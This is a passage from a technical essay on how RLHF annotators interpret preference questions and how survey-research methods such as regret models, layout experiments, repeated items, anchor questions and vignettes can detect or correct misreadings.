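Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is probably too strong. Neither dataset lists all the principles behind it, so the annotators were not trying to apply these 21 principles. A consensus can also rest on a single principle. GPT-4o's judgments are an imperfect standard too. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o, which supplied them, went against the consensus in under 1% of cases, compared with 9.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3.

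Reward models trained on the HH-RLHF choices went against the consensus in about 22% of cases. Random human errors should mostly cancel out in training, so this suggests that many of the human choices followed a pattern that a model could learn, although reward models also make their own mistakes.

Buyl and colleagues estimated what people prioritized when principles conflicted by fitting a weight to each principle, using the Bradley–Terry logistic formula with principles in place of answers. In HH-RLHF, people gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, but they didn't follow any one principle in every conflict. They gave little weight to being helpful or protecting free speech, as one would expect in data about harmlessness.

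### Three readings of "helpful"

Buyl and colleagues quote a statement from Anthropic that it largely let the crowdworkers for HH-RLHF decide for themselves what "helpfulness" and "harmfulness" meant. The crowdworkers could therefore read "helpful" in any of the three ways mentioned earlier, as informative, supportive or actionable. Suppose a user writes that they have failed their driving test and feel terrible. One answer explains how examiners mark the test, another comforts the user, and a third sets out a plan for practising and booking a new test. Annotators would choose a different answer under each reading.

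All three raters could make the same choices a week later, and so be perfectly consistent. But if the developer meant "actionable", two of them have answered a different question. Researchers can't detect this by repeating items, so they need other methods, such as tests of measurement invariance.

People's general statements about what they want don't reveal how they interpret ratings. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how much they valued qualities such as factuality and helpfulness, and later how much each quality had influenced their choice of model. The two sets of answers were only weakly related, perhaps because the conversations, the models or the form of the task affected what people noticed.

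PKU-SafeRLHF avoids part of the problem by asking separately which answer is more helpful and which is safer. The two questions produced different priorities among the 21 principles. The order of principles in annotators' general preferences differed from the order for helpfulness in 25.6% of pairs of principles, and from the order for safety in 32.1%. Annotators may therefore have taken "better" to mean something closer to "more helpful" than to "safer", but each figure has an uncertainty of about 4 points, so the difference isn't firm.

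Filtering annotators by consistency could make a misreading worse. Suppose a developer wants actionable answers and hires ten annotators. Six read "helpful" as informative and repeat their choices 95% of the time. The other four read it as the developer intended, but judging which plan would work is harder, so they repeat their choices only 80% of the time. A rule that keeps only annotators above 90% would remove all four who read "helpful" correctly. Agreement among the other six would probably rise, and the reward model would learn to prefer explanations to plans.

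## Experiments that change the question annotators answer

A developer who suspects that raters have misread a question can reword it, train the raters or redesign the form, as well as filter the answers afterwards. These changes may alter what people take the question to mean, and researchers can measure the effect by randomly assigning people to different versions. The most detailed experiments of this kind ask people to compare routes in a simple driving game. This task is very different from rating chatbots, but the researchers set the rules of the game, so they know what every route is worth under each reading of the question.

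### The most points or the best decisions

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) use a task in which a delivery van moves around a grid. The van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. A rater sees two short paths and answers "Which path do you prefer?"

Suppose the van starts five moves from its destination, and each path shows only the next three moves. (These numbers are invented, but the paper's example works the same way.) On path A, the van drives straight towards the destination, stops two moves short of it and loses 3 points. On path B, it drives the wrong way, picks up a coin on its last move and ends eight moves away, for a net loss of only 2 points. Someone will prefer B if they take the question to mean "Which path earned more points?" and A if they take it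 to mean "Which path shows better driving?"

The points earned within a path are its partial return, $R$. Most RLHF methods for tasks with several steps assume that people compare partial returns:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(R_A - R_B)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with partial return as the hidden score, and it predicts that 73% of raters will choose B. The alternative is that people compare regret, the amount that the van's decisions cost it compared with the best possible driving:

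$$\text{regret} = V_{\text{start}} - (R + V_{\text{end}}), \qquad P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\text{regret}_B - \text{regret}_A)$$

Here $V$ is the best total still available from a given square. It is 45 at the start, 48 at the end of path A and 42 at the end of path B. A's regret is 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0, because every move was optimal. B's regret is 45 − (−2 + 42) = 5, because three wasted moves and three more to undo them lose 6 points, and the coin gains 1. This formula predicts that 99% of raters will choose A.

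When luck affects the result, regret compares each decision with the best one available at the time, whatever happened next. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it was still a poor decision if tickets lose money on average.

### How people answer without guidance

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested which meaning people use when nobody tells them. They suspected that most people look ahead. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. Hardly anyone would call the first drive better, even though it has the higher partial return because it has lost nothing so far.

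The researchers taught people on Mechanical Turk the rules of the delivery game, with points expressed as dollars, and removed those who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep. That left 1,812 choices from 50 people. The regret formula fitted these choices better than partial return did, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing would give 0.69. These losses correspond to a typical probability of about 57% for the choices people made under regret, and 54% under partial return. So people lean towards regret, but neither formula describes their choices very well. The instructions may have encouraged this lean by describing the goal as maximizing the van's financial outcome over the whole task.

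A second test is more convincing because partial return alone can't explain its result. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the path that left the van better placed for the rest of the journey, with correlations of at least 0.3.

Misreading these choices does less damage than one might expect. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2024) works out what happens when choices based on regret go into a formula meant for choices based on partial return. The learned score for a move then measures how good the decision was rather than how many points it earned. In the van example, a move towards the destination scores 0 and a move away scores −2 (one point for the move and one for undoing it). A van that tries to maximize the sum of these scores still drives to its destination.

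Comparisons fix only the differences between scores. If training sets every score 2 points too high, the van earns 2 points for moving towards its destination and 0 for moving away. It can then earn points forever by driving back and forth without arriving. In simulations, the researchers largely avoided this by adding paths that continue after the van has arrived, when it can earn nothing more. They conclude that once developers deal with this problem, the wrong assumption is usually not ruinous, though it can still bias the van towards finishing or towards never finishing.

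### Showing, training and rewording

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to bring people's choices closer to the formula. They taught everyone the delivery game and its rewards, then randomly assigned people to a control group, a group steered towards partial return or a group steered towards regret. They tried three kinds of steering:

- **Showing the number.** The screen displayed each path's partial return or regret, without telling people to use it.
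- **Training.** People learned to calculate the number, practised on example pairs and received feedback on whether they had chosen correctly.
- **Rewording.** The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

The table shows how often people chose the path that each formula favours, first in the control group and then in the steered group. The researchers also fitted a reward to each group's choices and checked how often a simulated van following that reward drove almost perfectly.

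| Method | People per group | Choices matching partial return | Choices matching regret | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% | Better for both |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% | Worse for partial return, better for regret |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% | Better for both |
| Rewording | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% | Better for both |

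Showing annotators the number had a large effect, but the experiment is only a proof of concept. A developer who can calculate the number must already know the true reward, and so has no need to learn it from people.

Training is more practical, though it roughly doubled the length of a session. Trained people also answered differently worded questions, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from the effect of wording. Each group's choices, up to 500, came from only ten people, but the statistical tests treat them as independent. The researchers also excluded 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial-return group for poor understanding or inattention, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the groups may have differed in more than their training.

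The new game tested whether people could apply a rule learned in one setting to another. After training with the van, they judged a spaceship with different rewards. Training on partial return carried over well, but regret training had no effect on choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game was too tiring. The regret group did find it harder to focus, but rated the difficulty at only 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 in the partial-return group. They were also less confident that they could do the calculation. Another possible reason is that the control group's choices already matched regret 73% of the time, which left less room for training to increase the match.

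Rewording the question takes the least effort of these methods, but it worked only for partial return. The researchers had picked the wordings by a ranked-choice vote among themselves, so testing more versions on raters might produce a better one. In a follow-up with tunnels that sent the van to random places, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider how well the path had turned out and where the van had ended up, including the effects of luck, but the question moved choices significantly towards regret, which ignores luck.

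The results for learned rewards are harder to interpret because the researchers compared curves without a statistical test, and the rewards seemed to improve even where regret training had left people's choices unchanged. They conclude that all the training improved the learned rewards, but their summary table shows an exception. People trained on partial return in the delivery game followed the rule well, yet their choices produced worse rewards than the control group's. The likely cause is the unknown constant that could make a van drive back and forth. Partial return needs pairs in which one path finishes early to determine this constant, and few of the pairs did. When the researchers added 50 artificial choices between such paths, the learned rewards improved. So even raters who answer exactly the question the formula assumes can't make up for a poor selection of pairs.

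### One answer or a whole conversation

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues caution that the distinction between partial return and regret largely disappears in most current training of language models, which compares single responses to the same prompt. Because the prompt is the same, $V_{\text{start}}$ cancels out. If the conversation ends after the response, $V_{\text{end}}$ is zero for both, and the response with more reward also has less regret.

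The distinction also matters when the conversation continues. In the basil plant example, suppose a fourth response only asks how often the user waters the plant. It gives no advice, so it has little immediate value, but it may be the best first step towards the right advice. Raters will reject it if they judge what the user has received so far, but may choose it if they judge whether the chatbot made a good decision.

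Knox and colleagues (2024) point out that developers have trained chatbots for long conversations while treating each response as if nothing came after it. This practice is hard to justify if the reward model has learned partial returns, but it makes more sense if raters judge decisions, because their choices then already take later turns into account. The training algorithm is the same in either case, so we can't infer from its success how raters judge responses.

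The driving experiments are relevant to ordinary chatbot data mainly because they show that researchers can change how people answer a comparison without changing the rewards. They didn't measure how much a clearer definition of "helpful" would change raters' answers.

### Changing only the layout

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) used real text and kept the definitions the same. The title is their term for how the method of collecting labels affects the labels and the models trained on them. They had 917 people on Prolific judge whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. Everyone read the same tutorial, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. In each layout, three people judged each of the same 3,000 tweets.

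| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. It asked people to tick whichever labels applied, so they may have ticked one and moved on. The other layouts asked about each label separately. Kern and colleagues suspect the single screen is also the most common layout in practice, because it takes fewer clicks. When people went through all their tweets twice, they used each label less in the second round, perhaps because they were tired.

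These percentages could hide a lot of random disagreement, since different people used each layout. The models trained on the labels help separate this noise from the effect of layout, because training averages out much of it. For offensive language, the layout effect persisted after training. The four models trained on labels from the other layouts agreed less with the single-screen model (0.68 to 0.75) than with one another (0.86 to 0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Hate speech showed no such pattern. The effect on accuracy was modest. Tested on labels from all five layouts, the single-screen model scored 0.772 for offensive language and the others scored 0.792 to 0.802.

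These results don't show which layout is right, and Kern and colleagues offer two interpretations. If each tweet has a true label, the layout adds error. If the labels from every layout are equally valid, each layout defines a slightly different concept, and the developer has chosen one without noticing. A chatbot developer who asks annotators about helpfulness and harmlessness on one screen may also be choosing a concept without noticing.

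The order of the questions has a less predictable effect. Kern and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. In their own experiment, the same switch changed the figure by only 1.4 points. Beck, Eckman and colleagues found in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024) that the order of the items matters too.

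A form can also suggest an answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied how people check labels that an AI has already filled in. In an example from a 2025 lecture by Eckman, the annotator sees a table of a company's emissions and the figure that an AI has taken from it. The annotator either marks the figure as correct or marks it as incorrect and types in the right one. Annotators can mistakenly accept a wrong figure or change a right one, and Eckman concludes in the lecture that prefilled labels can bias them.

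On this form, accepting the AI's figure takes less work than rejecting it, much as answering "no" takes less work than answering "yes" in a survey where "yes" leads to follow-up questions. The same would be true if an AI preselected the response it judged better from a pair of chatbot responses and asked a rater to confirm it. People rarely objected to swapped choices in Wu's experiment, so a developer should treat such a confirmation as weaker evidence than a choice the rater made unprompted.

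### Answering in order to teach an AI

People sometimes answer the same question differently because they know what their answers will be used for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) studied this with the ultimatum game in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. One player proposes how to split a small sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

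*Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis, describes five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each. Participants who were told that their decisions would teach an AI to play a game were consistently more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. They kept doing so after the researchers told them that their decisions no longer trained anything. An earlier paper, Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, also reports that people give up money to make an AI fairer.

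Treiman and colleagues conclude that developers can't assume such data are an unbiased record of how people behave. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants to predict ordinary behaviour. RLHF differs because annotators nearly always know they are training an AI, and the developer may want to know how they think it should behave. A rater might enjoy a flattering answer but choose the blunt one because they think chatbots shouldn't flatter people. That choice correctly answers "Which response should the chatbot give?", but it creates a mismatch in the dataset if the question was "Which response do you prefer?"

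The game also involves money and a simple norm of fairness. Annotators comparing explanations of why leaves are yellow may have no such norm to teach. The effect is probably stronger for moral and political questions.

### Whose reading is right

These experiments show that changing the question can change the answer, but they can't show which question a developer should ask. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that this depends on the annotators' role, and gives examples of questions that suit each of three roles. Annotators may be extending the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may be giving evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how the system behaves.

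| Role | What the answer should reflect | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' judgment | "Which best fits company policy?" |
| Evidence about facts | What is true, as far as the annotator knows | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" |
| Evidence about a community | What other people think | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" |
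| Authority | The annotator's own decision | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" |

On this view, whether a reading is right depends on the participant's role. In the ultimatum game, someone who rejects a low offer to teach the AI fairness gives misleading evidence about how people normally play. But if the designers have given participants authority over the AI's behaviour, that person is using that authority as intended.

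Many instructions leave the role unclear. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they chose annotators partly by agreement with their own labels, which fits extension. But their instructions asked annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying by whose standard. Coyne calls the result fragmentation, in which some annotators will apply what they take to be company policy, others their own values, and others what they think the public believes. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. The explanation is plausible but still needs testing, and Coyne calls for experiments on how instructions affect annotators.

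Coyne recommends separating the qualities and collecting ratings of each in a way that suits it. A chatbot's designers can reasonably decide its tone, so annotators who judge tone can act as extensions of the designers. Judging whether a medicine's dose is correct requires evidence from people who know the subject, and judging whether a phrase is offensive requires evidence about a community. For political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance or decline to answer, Coyne favours giving annotators the authority to decide. Data collection would be more expensive, and the developer would still have to decide how much each quality counts.

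### Whether training hides what raters think

If a developer trains raters to follow a formula by telling them which answer is correct and correcting them until they comply, the data will fit the formula whether or not the raters agree with it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues respond to this objection that they aim to change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying rewards.

The study's data partly support both sides. After the training, participants rated how often they had agreed with the rule they learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return. People trained on regret were mostly learning to apply more carefully a rule they already thought was right. Those trained on partial return often disagreed with their rule but followed it just as closely, in about 75% of choices, so a developer looking only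 at the choices couldn't have told which group agreed with its rule.

Disagreeing with the rule isn't always a problem. Someone can think the points earned so far are a silly way to judge a path and still report them accurately, which is useful if the formula is designed for those reports. But the experiments can't show that training leaves people's values unchanged, because the researchers taught everyone what a coin and a sheep were worth before they made any choices.

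With chatbots, the developer is trying to learn the raters' values. Practice examples with correct answers would teach raters the developer's opinion of good responses along with the intended reading of the question. If the correct answer is always the shorter response, raters will learn to prefer short responses. The developer could avoid this by teaching the intended reading with examples where values hardly matter, then letting raters apply it to the real task. The spaceship experiment tested a similar approach, which failed for regret, the rule that people agreed with more.

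Whether the objection succeeds also depends on the annotators' role. If their role is to extend the designers' judgment, training them to agree with the designers is the point. If their authority comes from representing the public, Coyne argues that selecting them for agreement, calibrating them with worked examples and overruling them all suppress the independence that gives them this authority. A company that did these things while claiming to follow public opinion would also be misrepresenting its own decisions as the public's.

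Untrained raters' answers may also fail to convey their preferences. In the driving experiments, raters understood "Which path do you prefer?" in different ways, so anyone using a formula that assumes one reading will misinterpret answers based on the others. A developer could train some raters, give others the plain question, and ask the trained group how often they disagreed with the rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate datasets for different readings. In the lottery example, a developer could learn from answers about outcomes that winning is better than losing, and from answers about decisions that buying the ticket was a mistake.

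## Measuring how often raters misread a format

After rewording a question or training raters, a developer still has to check whether people answer the question as intended. Developers can rarely tell from ordinary preference data. Even the repeated scores in PRISM and PluriHarms mixed unstable judgments with reasonable differences, and ballot error rates leave out valid votes for a candidate the voter didn't mean to choose. Survey researchers learn more by adding items designed to detect misreading, such as a question they ask twice or one with a known answer. Each kind of item misses some errors, so raters can do well on one check while many of them misread the question.

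### Asking the same question twice

In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) studied surveys in which people choose between two profiles, such as political candidates, whose features the researchers vary at random. They reran eight published studies with 3,289 people. After five choices, each person saw the first pair again with left and right switched. People chose the same profile between 73.0% and 80.7% of the time, depending on the study. All participants had passed an attention check, and nobody reported noticing the repeat.

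People answer simpler questions more consistently. In a separate survey with two rounds about a week apart, people repeated 79.5% of their choices between candidates, but 86.7% to 97.4% of their answers to ordinary questions about party and policy. Choosing between two chatbot responses is more like choosing between candidates, because each response may be better in some ways and worse in others.

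An agreement rate can be converted into a rate of swap errors. Suppose each person prefers one option and has a probability $s$ of choosing the other by mistake. The two answers agree if both are right or both are swapped:

$$\text{agreement} = (1-s)^2 + s^2, \qquad s = \frac{1-\sqrt{2 \times \text{agreement} - 1}}{2}$$

If people agree with themselves 75% of the time, the swap rate $s$ is (1 − √0.5)/2, or 14.6%. This is well below the 25% disagreement rate because either of the two answers can be the wrong one. The eight studies' agreement rates correspond to swap rates of about 11% to 16%.

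Swaps pull every result towards an even split, and the correction reverses this:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} - s}{1 - 2s}$$

Correcting for a swap rate of 14.6% raises an observed preference of 60% to 64.1%. In a Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores would grow from 0.41 to 0.58.

The formula assumes that all raters are about equally error-prone, and it underestimates the average swap rate when they aren't. For example, agreement would also be 75% if half the raters had firm views and the other half tossed a coin each time, but the average swap rate would be 25%. If 60% of ratings then favored an option, 70% of the raters with firm views would have preferred it.

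Clayton and colleagues found that consistency varied between groups of people, and recommend estimating it separately for each group a researcher wants to compare. Across 4,422 differences between groups, the correction made about 82% larger and 12% smaller, and reversed about 5%.

They found no systematic link between consistency and the content of the profiles, but that finding probably doesn't apply to chatbots. In the small study of personalized answers described earlier, people repeated 74% of the choices they had marked "much better" and 59% of those they had marked "slightly better". The formula gives swap rates of 15% and 29%. A developer who used a single rate for both would correct the clear preferences too much and the slight ones too little.

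Another problem is that raters may remember their first choice and repeat it to be consistent, which will make the swap rate look too low. Raters easily forget a table of a candidate's features, but they may remember a strange or funny chatbot response.

Repeats also miss any mistake that a rater makes both times. Suppose 60% of raters would choose response A if they understood the question, but one in five thinks it is about thoroughness and always tries to choose B. Without any slips, A would get 48% of the choices. If every rater also has a swap rate of 14.6%, accidentally choosing the other response that often, A gets 48.6%. Raters still agree with themselves 75% of the time, the same as if nobody had misread the question. The correction then moves A's share from 48.6% to 48.0%, slightly further from the 60% that the developer wanted to measure.

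### Questions with a known order

For rankings, a researcher can add an anchor question, whose correct answer anyone paying attention should know. Atsusaka and Kim (2025), in *Addressing Measurement Errors in Ranking Questions for the Social Sciences*, asked 1,082 American adults to rank their political party, race, gender and religion by importance to their identity. For the anchor question, just before or after this one, the same people ranked four communities by size: household, neighbourhood, city or town, and state.

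If $c$ is the share of people who get the anchor right and $J$ is the number of items, then

$$\text{random share} = 1 - \frac{c - 1/J!}{1 - 1/J!}$$

The $1/J!$ term accounts for lucky guesses. Four items have 24 possible orders, so someone answering at random has a 1 in 24 chance of being right. In the survey, 69.7% of people ranked the communities correctly, which implies that 31.6% answered at random. Rounding 69.7% to 70% gives an estimate of 31.3%.

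The next step is to remove the random answers from the results of the real question. Suppose 40% of raters put a particular item first. Out of 1,000 raters, 313 answered at random and gave the item a quarter of their first places, or about 78. The remaining 322 first places came from 687 people who gave real answers, so the item's share among them is 46.8%:

$$\frac{0.40 - 0.313 \times 0.25}{1 - 0.313} = 0.468$$

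The example assumes that the software shuffled the items for each person. As with donkey voting, shuffling keeps the answers of people who just follow the printed order but spreads their first places evenly across the items, which pulls every item's share towards 25%. Such answers can be common. When Atsusaka and Kim asked people to rank four blank lines, 57.9% ranked them in the order listed.

Shuffling also provides a way to detect random answers. If everyone answers according to their opinions, each of the 24 possible patterns down the page should appear about 4.2% of the time, whatever those opinions are. Among people who got the community question wrong, 13.1% had marked 1-2-3-4. This excess indicates that some answers are random, but not how many.

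The correction assumes that random answers are equally common in the anchor and in the real question, which is hard to check. Atsusaka and Kim tried several checks in the same survey and got very different results. The last column shows how each estimate would change the 40% in the example.

| Check | Estimated share of random answers | Corrected first-place share |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary attention checks | 14–15% | 42–43% |
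| Ranking communities by size | 32% | 47% |
| Repeating the real question | 34% | 48% |
| Ranking four items in an order given in the question | 49% | 54% |
| Ranking four items alphabetically | 58% | 61% |

The attention checks came earlier in the survey, when people may have been fresher, and did not involve ranking. The last two questions look easy, but Atsusaka and Kim suspect that many people recognized them as tricks and refused to cooperate. They prefer the community question because it resembles the real one, and they advise researchers to test an anchor on a small sample first and ask people who fail it to explain their answers. When researchers are in doubt, an anchor that is slightly too easy is safer, because it corrects too little and doesn't create a false strong preference.

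The formula also treats every wrong answer as random, even one from someone who sincerely thinks of a large city as bigger than a small state.

The survey gives little support for the simpler approach of deleting everyone who fails a check. The correlations between the checks were all below 0.3, so people who failed one often passed another. Deleting those who failed an attention check or changed their answer to the repeated question barely affected the average rankings. Even among people who gave the same ranking twice, 8.9% had marked 1-2-3-4, about double the expected share. People who follow the printed order both times will pass a repeated question if the order stays the same, so the items are worth shuffling again before the repeat.

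The 46.8% applies only to people who gave real answers. If the others answered at random because all four items mattered equally to them, the original 40% better describes the whole group.

For chatbot responses, a developer could write an anchor set of four answers of similar length: one correct, one with a minor error, one mostly wrong and one about a different subject. In a pairwise comparison, a random choice has an even chance of being right, so the share of random choices is twice the error rate. If raters get 95% of anchor pairs right, about 10% of their choices are random.

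An anchor like this won't catch a rater who thinks "helpful" means emotionally supportive, because that rater will also rank the irrelevant answer last. It can reveal a misreading only if the misreading changes the ranking.

### Fixed examples for comparing scales

Two careful people can agree about a response and still give it different ratings. Researchers call this differential item functioning, a term from educational testing, where it means that equally able students have different chances of getting a question right.

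King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed using anchoring vignettes to measure differences in how people use a rating scale. People rate themselves, then use the same scale to rate several fictional people in short descriptions. Because everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in those ratings should show how people use the scale.

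Reference responses could serve the same purpose when people rate chatbots. For example, two annotators who rate different responses from 1 to 7 could also both rate the same weak, middling and strong references.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reference | 3 | 1 |
| Middling reference | 6 | 3 |
| Strong reference | 7 | 5 |
| New response | 5 (response X) | 4 (response Y) |
| Position among the references, from 1 to 7 | 3 | 5 |
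| Position from weak (0) to strong (1) | 0.50 | 0.75 |

X has the higher raw rating, but Rater 1 put X below the middling reference, while Rater 2 put Y above that reference. King and colleagues number the possible positions from 1 (below the weakest reference) to 7 (above the strongest), with even numbers for ties, so X gets 3 and Y gets 5. This method uses only the order of the ratings, so it doesn't require equal steps between them. The calculation in the last row does require equal steps, because it divides the distance from the weak reference by the distance between the weak and strong references. X scores (5 − 3)/(7 − 3) = 0.5 on this measure, and Y again scores higher.

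A reversal like this occurred in 2002 surveys that asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexican respondents, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election. But 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that of a fictional man who can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares and "suffers in silence". After the correction, the Mexican respondents ranked higher.

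King and colleagues had no independent measure of political influence in that case, so they also tested the method on eyesight. Under a standard threshold model, people's ratings of their own vision did not differ significantly between China and Slovakia. The vignette method showed worse vision in China, as did an eye chart.

The method makes two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people use the scale the same way to rate themselves as to rate the fictional people. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone sees the same level of the same quality in each description, apart from random error.

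Both assumptions are questionable. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues repeat the economist Angus Deaton's objection that readers may differ in how well they can imagine another person's situation. Readers may also fill in missing details from their own lives. Researchers who tested the assumptions on older people in England rejected both for ratings of physical and mental functioning, although a weaker test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning.

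*Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency* describes a direct test. People described and rated their own health, and in a later interview rated vignettes that were really descriptions of themselves. If they used the scale consistently, the two ratings should not differ systematically.

Response consistency is easier to achieve with chatbots, because annotators rate text they didn't write, whether it is a reference or an ordinary response. The developer can mix the two together so that annotators don't treat the references differently. Annotators also have to imagine fewer details when they rate a complete response than when they rate a person described in three sentences.

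Equivalence is the more serious problem, because vignettes correct for different uses of the scale but assume that everyone has understood the question. Suppose the strong reference is accurate but curt, and a rater who values warmth gives it a 3. The correction would treat the 3 as a sign of harshness and raise that rater's other scores, including those for warm responses with bad advice.

### Rating the darkness of a circle

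Benjamin and colleagues tried to avoid the problems with vignettes by using pictures. They asked people on Mechanical Turk to answer 18 calibration questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine were vignettes and nine were visual, such as how dark a circle was or how curvy a line was. The main analysis used the 3,358 people who passed strict quality checks.

They describe each person's use of the scale with two numbers, a shifter $\alpha_i$ and a stretcher $\beta_i$:

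$$r_{iq} = \gamma + \alpha_i + \beta_i(w_q - \gamma) + \text{error}$$

Here $r_{iq}$ is person $i$'s rating of item $q$, and $w_q$ is the average rating everyone would give it. The centre, $\gamma$, was about 60. Someone with a shifter of 0 and a stretcher of 0.5 would give a 70 to an item with an average rating of 80, and a 50 to an item with an average of 40. People differed a lot. The shifters had a standard deviation of 7.9 points, and 95% of the stretchers lay between about 0.4 and 1.6.

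The equation assumes that one person's ratings are a linear function of another's, which fitted the calibration data fairly well. Threshold models can make a similar assumption, since Fabian et al. (2024) show that the common ordered probit model implies evenly spaced categories when the ratings themselves are normally distributed.

People who gave higher ratings to the pictures of circles also gave higher ratings to their own lives, but the correlation was only 0.12. For the vignettes it was 0.39, perhaps because they were closer in subject to the life ratings, or because the instructions told people to imagine that everything else in their lives was unchanged. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in scale use comes from a general habit and the rest depends on the subject, so pictures alone would miss a good part of it. For a chatbot dataset, reference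 responses are probably a better choice, with pictures used to check whether a difference comes from the scale or from the text.

Even 18 questions are too few to correct individual raters. The typical standard error of a person's estimated stretcher was 0.27, while the estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.38. Dividing by such an imprecise estimate can produce absurd scores, so Benjamin and colleagues instead correct averages and correlations for whole samples. A developer could use the same approach to compare annotators in two countries, but the individual estimates are too imprecise for rescaling each annotator's ratings.

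To test the correction, researchers asked people to rate their height from 0 to 100 and report it in feet and inches. The standardized relationship between the two rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after the correction, where 1 would be a perfect match. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. The corrected figures also allow for random error in the ratings, which would raise them even if everyone used the scale identically, so the test doesn't show how much of these large gains comes from correcting scale use.

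Kaiser (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being"*, calls the method a major innovation but wants it tested on more diverse and reliable samples.

### Consistent raters with different readings

A developer can find raters who consistently answer a different question by collecting ratings of narrower qualities along with helpfulness. Suppose two groups of annotators rate the same responses for accuracy, warmth and helpfulness. In the first group, an extra point of accuracy goes with 0.8 more points of helpfulness, and an extra point of warmth goes with 0.1 more. In the second group, the figures are 0.2 for accuracy and 0.7 for warmth. The two groups might give the same average helpfulness rating, even though the first mostly takes "helpful" to mean accurate and the second mostly takes it to mean warm.

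Tests of measurement invariance make this comparison formally by checking whether the same questions cluster together in each group, whether each question carries the same weight, and whether people with the same underlying judgment give the same average rating. If only the averages differ, one group is probably harsher, but if the weights differ, the groups may be judging different things.

Response styles can confuse the result, because a group that avoids the ends of the helpfulness scale will have smaller weights. But its weights should all shrink by the same factor, for example from 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.05, so a change in their ratio is better evidence of a different reading.

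Vignettes can provide a similar warning. If annotators in one country consistently rank the vignettes in a different order from annotators in another, they are probably judging more than one quality. Random error also produces reversals, so King and colleagues recommend looking for those related to a known characteristic of the respondents.

These tests rely on comparing groups, so if everyone shares a misreading, the weights will match and the tests won't detect it. They also can't distinguish a misreading from a difference in values, because someone who understands the question perfectly may still think warmth is the most helpful thing a response can offer.

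Cognitive interviews can help with both problems, because the researcher asks people what they thought the question meant. Clayton and colleagues recommend giving a draft survey to a few people, then discussing each question with them, and repeating this after every revision.

King and colleagues give an example of what researchers can learn from such interviews. They had considered describing a very healthy person as someone who could run 20 km. But some people in sub-Saharan Africa explained that only someone strange, or even mentally unwell, would think of running that far, so they saw this person as less healthy than someone who could run 5 km.

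Interviews are slow and better for discovering misreadings than for counting them. If 10% of annotators share a misreading, 30 interviews have a 96% chance of including at least one annotator who has it. But people don't always reveal how they understood a question, and if the interviewer notices the misreading only half the time, the chance of finding it falls to 79%.

### An audit with 100 annotators

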